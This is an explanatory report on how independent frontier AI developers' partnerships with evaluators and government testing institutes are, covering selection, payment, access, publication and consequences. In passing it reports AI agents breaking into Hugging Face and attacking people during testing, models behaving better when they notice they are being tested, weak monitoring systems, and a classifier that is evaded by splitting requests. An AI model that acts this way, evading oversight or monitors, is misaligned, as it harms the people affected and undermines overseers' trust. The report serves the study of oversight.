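# How independent are AI developers' safety partnerships with governments, defence bodies and civil society?

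## The partners, the risks and five tests of independence

AI safety partnerships are arrangements between frontier developers and outside bodies that test their models, help protect them against misuse or check the developers' claims about their dangers. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their partners range from government institutes and nuclear agencies to small nonprofits and campaign groups. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the developer has a lot of influence over the terms. A partner that depends on the developer for access, and sometimes for income, may find it hard to report bad news, and the public has few ways of knowing whether it has held any back.

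Most of the work concerns two dangers. Catastrophic misuse is when people use a model to cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot stop. Developers and their partners look for both with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and with red-teaming, in which people try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use or behaviour. A common one is the classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into categories such as harmless and concerning. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims.

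### Why a developer needs outsiders

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk that AI developers struggle to assess alone. Governments classify the design information a tester would need to check a model's answers, and few people at AI companies have the clearance to see it. A physicist on the staff may notice that a model has written a page on weapon design, but she cannot tell whether it is right, and if it is, she probably should not have it. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, wrote in a 2025 report on outside assessment that third parties may be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas where developers lack the data or expertise. Biology poses a milder version of the same problem. Much of the science is public, but judging which step would defeat an amateur takes laboratory experience, and most people who have it work outside AI companies.

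With loss of control, the position is nearly the reverse. Developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, so the case for involving outsiders rests on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* why openness alone would not create that trust. Developers have good reasons to keep some details private, because a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to break it, and much of what they could publish means little without expert interpretation. The paper proposes the arrangement that investors already rely on for company accounts, in which an independent expert examines the private material and publishes a conclusion that others can use.

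Developers also have an interest in passing their own tests. They compete on capability and speed while judging whether their own products are too risky to sell, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety staff to narrow a test's scope or sign off early. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts even when they are honest, and Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where excessive self-certification preceded the Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

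Both sides of the argument over outside assessment have a stake in it. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain if every developer had to have one. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies being assessed, and it maintains that outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it. The Forum is right that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside groups can do rigorous work. Still, Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American government institutes has found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

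### Who the partners are

Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing AI models in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. UK AISI gives priority to chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, and systems that act on their own. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such institutes, NAAIMES (2026), which dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and now focuses on the science of evaluation.

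Nuclear and defence agencies bring knowledge that private evaluators cannot lawfully obtain on their own. In the United States, the main agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Defence departments also buy AI models, so the same government can be both a developer's adviser and its customer.

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR, an American group that assesses whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Apollo Research specialises in deception by models and SecureBio in biological risk, while companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs are paid to attack safeguards. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluation of frontier models,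 including those at government institutes. These included over 100 technical staff at UK AISI, which had £66 million a year.

Industry bodies let developers agree on common methods and share information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding firms later admitted Meta and Amazon, describes its members' practices but does not set standards for them.

Campaign and expert groups mostly work from outside, with the same access as an ordinary user, although developers also invite individual experts to advise them or join a red team. Outside groups can still be effective without special access. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit the Algorithmic Justice League, a civil society group, with exposing that the US government's tests of face recognition had for years failed to measure how error rates differed by race.

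### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

The present arrangements grew out of a fairly informal exercise. In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to attack the model. OpenAI reports in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model and its testing, that it engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law. OpenAI chose the experts itself, and acknowledged that they tended to have higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also said that the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

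Beth Barnes had left OpenAI that summer, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations and partly, as she told TIME, because she expected to be more effective arguing for safety from outside. Her group, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had the more specific task of testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The group concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet do so. However, ARC's testers had worked only with early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further on a particular task). The version OpenAI released had a longer memory within a conversation and solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had been among the earlier versions' limits. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version itself before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

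Barnes's group became METR in December 2023. Some people had mistaken it for an auditor, so METR published a correction saying that its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations and did not provide meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect release decisions. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its statement deserves some weight because evaluators seldom point out the limits of their own work.

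In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publicly committed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to red-team their models internally and externally. They also agreed to draw on independent domain experts for every major release of a model more powerful than those already on the market. The risks to test for included weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Under the commitments, each company could decide who counted as independent, what those experts could see and what would happen if they found a problem.

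Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues make a similar point in their main complaint, that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

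Sixteen companies, including xAI, the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai and Samsung, agreed to the Seoul commitments of May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The 2023 commitments contain no such stopping rule. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It should consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate", and it must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks, a promise that, read literally, it could keep by explaining that no outsider does.

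Developers have since promised much more, including in the White House Accord of September 2026 on controls and outside audits. After that year's incidents with AI agents, some have also agreed to let evaluators' staff work inside their companies.

### Five questions to put to any arrangement

METR's objections to calling its early work an audit concerned what it could see, what it could publish and what its findings would lead to. Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in fields from nursing homes to company accounts, put equal weight on who selects the auditor and who pays. They conclude that if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards, a third-party audit may be indistinguishable in practice from a company auditing itself. These points yield five tests of independence.

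| Test | Question | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who picks the evaluator, and who picks the question? | The evaluator's name and brief in the system card |
| Payment | Who pays, whether in money, free use of models or future work? | The evaluator's funding page and its policy on conflicts of interest |
| Access | What may the evaluator see, in which version of the model, and for how long? | The evaluator's own list of what it could not test |
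| Publication | Who decides what the public reads, and when? | Whether the evaluator publishes under its own name and marks what it left out |
| Consequence | What must the developer do after a bad finding? | A threshold that the developer fixed beforehand, and any delay or change that followed |

Outsiders who look for information about a partnership's independence will often find none. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually engage evaluators under confidential contracts, and that system cards sometimes don't even name the evaluator.

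Selection covers the question as well as the evaluator, because a developer can choose an excellent group and give it a task that is unlikely to reveal serious risks. Raji and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, helped frame the questions for its own audit. An AI developer could similarly ask a biosecurity group to test whether a model knows facts about pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that such a test may measure general knowledge of microbiology and miss the model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

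Arthur Andersen is the usual warning about payment. It audited the energy company Enron while earning consulting fees from it, and was afraid to lose those fees. AI evaluators can depend on developers in less visible ways. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it does use large quantities of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. Access to models can have a similar effect to payment, because an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that owns it. Brundage and colleagues fear that this may soften conclusions even when no money changes hands.

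The question of access is partly how much an evaluator can see and partly who chooses what it sees. Raji and colleagues cite a study of PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accountancy firm whose factory audits missed major violations partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews in advance. Most AI evaluators have only the access of a paying customer, and those given access before release rarely get more than a few weeks. Embedded evaluators have the deepest access, with staff who work inside the developer and can use its internal systems.

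Some redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication at the developer's request, is reasonable, because a complete account of how a model helped with a nerve agent should not be published. The test is whether the developer can also remove findings that embarrass it. HireVue, another maker of hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own product and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the audit. A risk report, in which a developer publishes its own argument about how dangerous its models are, does not meet the test either, although an evaluator's review of one can be useful.

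Consequence is the hardest test to pass. Many partnerships with governments rest on a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that usually creates no enforceable duties. Developers can reasonably argue against binding rules on the grounds that a rule is only as good as the test that triggers it. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in 2024 that "the evals are not ready," and a rule that ties a release to an unreliable test will sometimes block a safe model. But a dangerous model can also pass an unreliable test, and without binding rules a developer can ignore bad results and still advertise good ones.

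### A partnership that constrains nothing

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield's terms are generous. A government health agency picks the evaluator, a charitable fund pays for the work, and the evaluator writes its own questions. For eight weeks the evaluator's biologists have access to the final version of the model, a version without safeguards and the classifier's records. They can also phone the engineers who built the model. They may publish anything except laboratory details that would help an attacker.

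They find that novices complete a dangerous procedure far more often with the unprotected model than with a search engine. They also find that the classifier misses about a third of harmful requests when a user splits them into innocent-looking pieces. The day after their report comes out, four Larkfield managers discuss the findings for an hour. Two days later the model goes on sale with the same classifier, which the contract allows because it only obliges Larkfield to give the findings due consideration. The announcement thanks the evaluator and cites the assessment as a reason for customers to trust the product.

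Publishing the report can itself have consequences for Larkfield. Journalists may cover it, a large customer may hesitate, and a regulator with the right powers may open an inquiry. Sometimes that will be enough, but it depends on people outside the arrangement who are able and willing to act, and Larkfield has not had to agree to any of these consequences.

Suppose the agreement also barred Larkfield from releasing the model if the classifier misses more than one in twenty such requests, until the evaluator has retested a repaired version, and the health agency could enforce this in court. Larkfield would then have a reason to care who picks the evaluator, who pays it, how long it stays and what it may publish, and would presumably start to bargain over all of them. A developer that readily concedes those points may be doing so because the result has no consequences for it.

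## Choosing and paying an evaluator

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, which tested taking both decisions away from factories.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

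In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, samples the boiler smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were skipping some of the tests.

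Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor assigned to it at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Technical staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that these checks would happen but not when. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

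Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to a later summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. So the false reports came more from the old system than from a few bad firms.

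The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to the later summary. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator did use those penalties, and had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost a tenth of plants in the year before the trial. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

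The researchers introduced the new rules together, so the trial cannot show how much each rule contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depend on one another. A generous fixed fee would achieve little without rechecks, since a plant could still pay the auditor on the side. Rechecks would also do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning work. The researchers raised the central fund themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether auditors would be as frank if the polluters had provided the money.

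### Enron and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also earned millions from the company in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that it ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer that can decide who may audit, investigate auditors and fine them. The law also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Congress left out compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, had asked for. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had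 fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, often charge the borrower whose debt they are rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effects. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which at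 least stops a borrower from withholding the fee until it likes the rating.

### Where AI is a poor match

AI evaluation has no equivalent of a numerical pollution limit, which a second team can check by sampling the same pipe ten days later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply much beyond the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave better. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about a model, so a gap between their results would not show that either had slanted its report, and there would be no true reading on which to base a bonus for accuracy.

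Gujarat also had a surplus of auditors. In the trial's first year 42 firms were active, more of them wanted the researchers' assignments than the available plants allowed, and any certified firm could audit any plant of this class. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. These organisations specialise, so a group that tests knowledge of viruses can't replace one that studies deception. There are also very few companies to assess, so an evaluator that loses OpenAI as a client loses a large part of the frontier market, while an auditor that loses one textile mill can approach hundreds of others.

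The biggest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluations is probably that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, while an AI evaluator mostly reports to the developer and sometimes to the public. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Random assignment and a central fund would make an AI evaluator's reports more honest, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to act on them.

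In one respect AI evaluators start from a better position. Some of them refuse the developers' money, which Gujarat's auditors could hardly have done.

### Who does the choosing

A developer chooses the type of assessment as well as the evaluator and the question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods, from methodology reviews, in which they comment on OpenAI's. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It had deliberately trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could, and it asked outsiders to criticise this experiment instead of running their own. The choice was sound because few bodies outside the large developers have the equipment for such work. OpenAI also changed the experiment in response to the reviews and gave reasons for the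 advice it rejected. Even so, the reviewers were assessing OpenAI's own work on a question that OpenAI had chosen.

The developer may also choose the individual evaluators. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its internal models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised terms under which OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which OpenAI staff they speak to. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent company has sued OpenAI. A developer does need to vet people who will handle unreleased models, as it would vet its own staff. But it could also use a security veto to exclude a researcher with a record of awkward findings, and outsiders cannot tell the two uses apart unless the developer has to give its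 reason.

### Who pays now

METR goes furthest in refusing developers' money. It won't even accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that it was promised about $17 million in 2024 through a philanthropic initiative housed at TED. It received $13.6 million in contributions that year, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors often pay commitments over several years, so METR's yearly income has probably not grown fivefold, but the increase is still very large for a group with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

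METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Having this many donors makes it hard for any one of them to dictate a conclusion. But donations can stop, and Koivula and Tlaie thought in mid-2025 that they were too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's success since then came in a year of alarming incidents, and less famous evaluators may not be able to repeat it.

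OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or in credit for using its models. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results. That promise is useful, but it does not cover whether OpenAI will hire the assessor again. An auditor of a plant in Gujarat had reason to be lenient even if the contract did not require it, because both sides knew that the plant could hire someone else the next year.

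Anthropic's arrangement looks more like Andersen's. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to large organisations, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

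Andersen sold advice to Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture's conflict of interest is arguably worse, because it has a stake in customers adopting the products whose safeguards it is testing. Accenture is large enough that it could perhaps do without Anthropic's business, but Andersen was one of the five largest accountancy firms in the world and still gave way to Enron.

Other commercial evaluators seek money from investors or from the buyers of AI. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. When the client pays, the evaluator has much less reason to flatter the developer, as with the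 rating agency that investors paid. But clients mostly want to know whether a system will work for them. They have little reason to pay to find out whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent, because the harm would fall on other people. Curi adds that some existing evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models, and Booz Allen's head of AI complains that many still measure only performance.

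The oddest case is Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). That summer, as OpenAI tried to work out how its models had caused several security breaches, its leaders considered buying Goodfire, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that the deal failed because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's smaller investors, having put in $1 million in 2025.

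OpenAI then named Goodfire as one of its four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, says this looks a lot like contract work, and he is right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and OpenAI should pay for it. But Goodfire's assessment should not count as independent evidence, because Goodfire depends on developers as customers, and one of them was recently ready to discuss a price for the company of over four times its valuation.

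### Ties that don't appear in the accounts

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for access to new models. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". Some academics also depend on companies for computing power, and Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that this changes the questions they ask.

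Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the real test of independence is whether an evaluator loses business after an unflattering report. METR's record is fairly encouraging. In March 2026 it published several new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and Anthropic still let it review parts of its August risk report. METR staff helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and in October METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Less than a month later OpenAI signed it up again, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed. A well-known evaluator can perhaps survive bad reports that a small one could not. Outsiders can apply the same test to any evaluator by checking whether it tested the developer's next model after a critical report.

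People, as well as information, move between developers and evaluators. A researcher left Anthropic for METR in 2026. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that it works out of a research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

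Former employees may also own shares in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their equity for some time, so a new recruit to an evaluator may profit if the developer does well. An evaluator's staff may also hope for a job at a company they are assessing, where the pay is usually much higher. There is little direct evidence that such ties have changed an AI evaluator's findings, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a softened sentence or an omitted question would leave little trace.

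The case for tolerating some of these ties is that few other people are qualified to do the evaluations. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluation, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people being assessed. An evaluator with no such history might be independent but lack the expertise to find problems.

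### The charge of ideology

The evaluators faced a different set of critics in September 2026, when members of the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported the attacks by senior figures in the middle of the month. Curi found that critics had singled out individuals at METR for their ties to the movement, and that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

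METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano was appointed after the investigation. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers were well suited to judging their models. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that some critics see the campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

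These replies mostly answer the charge about companies, but the charge about belief has some merit. Some of METR's money comes through funds with roots in effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy, and in stating its mission METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI. People who have built their careers on a danger may be too ready to see it. But that bias would make them harsher on developers, the opposite of what closeness to the companies would do, so critics who allege both should say whether they think a given report is too harsh or too lenient.

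The published findings don't look like the work of people determined to raise the alarm. Beth Barnes's team, which later became METR, gave a mostly reassuring answer about GPT-4 when an alarming one would have made it famous. Mallen, whose colleague at Redwood took part in the Hugging Face investigation, told NPR there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not scheme towards long-term goals, which he called really good news. Publishing evaluators' methods in enough detail for a sceptic to repeat the work would guard against ideology better than testing their beliefs. The critics have also struggled to name a replacement. Suggestions in September included Elon Musk's proposal that American and Chinese developers review each other's models.

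### What would make evaluators more independent

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies this came to between $10 million and $50 million in 2025, roughly what a big American company pays for its financial audit. Five such contributors would supply $50 million to $250 million a year, compared with METR's $71 million in pledges. A fund of this size could also pay a second group to repeat some of the first group's tests, which is the closest AI could come to Gujarat's rechecks. A disagreement between the groups would expose careless work, though it would not prove bad faith. Anthropic pays Accenture itself but has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

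Pooled funding would stop an evaluator from depending on the one developer it evaluates, but evaluators as a group would still depend on the industry for money. Developers share an interest in lenient standards, and if contributions are voluntary, any developer can stop paying after an unfavourable report. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the pool, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors who pool money risk breaking antitrust law. A compulsory levy would be better, because no developer could threaten to stop paying, but it would need legislation.

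Having a third party assign the auditor has the strongest evidence behind it, since an auditor has little reason to please a company that cannot rehire it. Several bodies could do this. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, modelled the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body would be weakened by having to test the companies that founded it. Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, and Freedman argues that without public oversight, evaluators may start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their revenue. A licence alone would not prevent this. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates they could lose for lying, but they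 lied anyway because the plants still hired them.

Developers can fairly object that an assigned evaluator may lack the skill for a particular job or may leak confidential information. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A sensible compromise would let the outside body shortlist qualified groups and let the developer strike one off only for a written reason. The evaluator would be free to publish that it had been refused.

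Rotation is the weakest of these reforms on its own. Koivula and Tlaie would replace assessors after a set period, as listed companies in Britain must replace their auditors. An assessor that must leave has less future business to protect, and its successor may notice what it missed. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of its audits falsely reported compliance. If the audited company picks the successor, it can use each change to look for a more lenient one. AI evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and in some specialisms there may be nobody else to take over.

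Conflict-of-interest rules cost less, and evaluators can adopt them without anyone's permission. Several have signed up to a standard called AEF-1, which includes a list of questions about conflicts and testing conditions. Disclosing a conflict lets readers discount a report but doesn't remove the conflict. Under METR's own policy, METR itself weighs "required skills and potential bias". Stricter rules could bar people from assessing a company while they hold shares in it, or for a year or two after leaving it. Each ban would shrink an already small pool of experts, so it makes sense for the rules to be strictest where they wouldn't exclude any experts. For example, Accenture could give up its sales partnership with Anthropic and keep all its engineers.

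A developer that wants to start before any of this exists can borrow from the rating agencies' agreement of 2008. It can pay the whole fee and hand over the model credits before testing begins, and guarantee the same access to its next two models whatever the evaluator finds in the first. Until that guarantee ran out, the evaluator would not risk its fee or its access by being blunt. The contract should also set an end date and rule out renewal, so that the evaluator has no reason to soften its last report to win another contract.

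## Testing agreements with government institutes

Government institutes avoid the problem that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits because they don't depend on fees from the developers they test. But they can usually test a model only if its developer agrees to supply it. CAISI in the United States and the UK AISI both depend on such agreements. Their testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed. In 2026, however, the UK lost early access to a major model, CAISI stopped publishing its results, and AI agents attacked real people and companies during testing.

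### How a test before release works

The process starts with a written agreement, often a memorandum of understanding. It covers access to new models, usually both before and after release, and any joint research.

The developer usually gives testers access by letting them send requests to its own servers, so the company keeps the model and can end the arrangement. Under the agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This is useful because if a model with safeguards refuses to attack a computer network, testers learn that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it.

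To measure hacking ability, UK AISI puts an AI agent into a cyber range, a simulated network, and gives it a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. In April 2026 it published the results of such a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. To measure safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get the model to help with something it should refuse.

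The testers report privately to the developer, sometimes daily. The developer decides what to fix, may send back a repaired version for retesting, and then decides whether to release the model. Afterwards the institute may publish some of its findings.

Under a testing agreement, a developer can prevent a test by withholding the model, and it can also offer an unfinished version or reject a proposed fix. An institute can decline a test or keep its questions secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them, but it can't stop a release by refusing to test. The American government has at times held back a model, but it used powers from outside the testing agreements, such as export controls.

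### The agreements and the changes of mission

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had a limited period of access before the model's release on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). In November, weeks after customers had begun using the model, the institutes published their findings for each subject they had tested, along with a longer technical report.

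In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into CAISI. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, said that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The Commerce Department said in its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the department, CAISI's job is to evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping it secure, which gives CAISI some reason to go easy on the industry it evaluates.

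MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. That description does not specify which tests the two sides added or dropped. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026, when CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies were therefore handing over models fairly regularly, but the total does not show how many tests found a serious problem or led to a change.

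The centre has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

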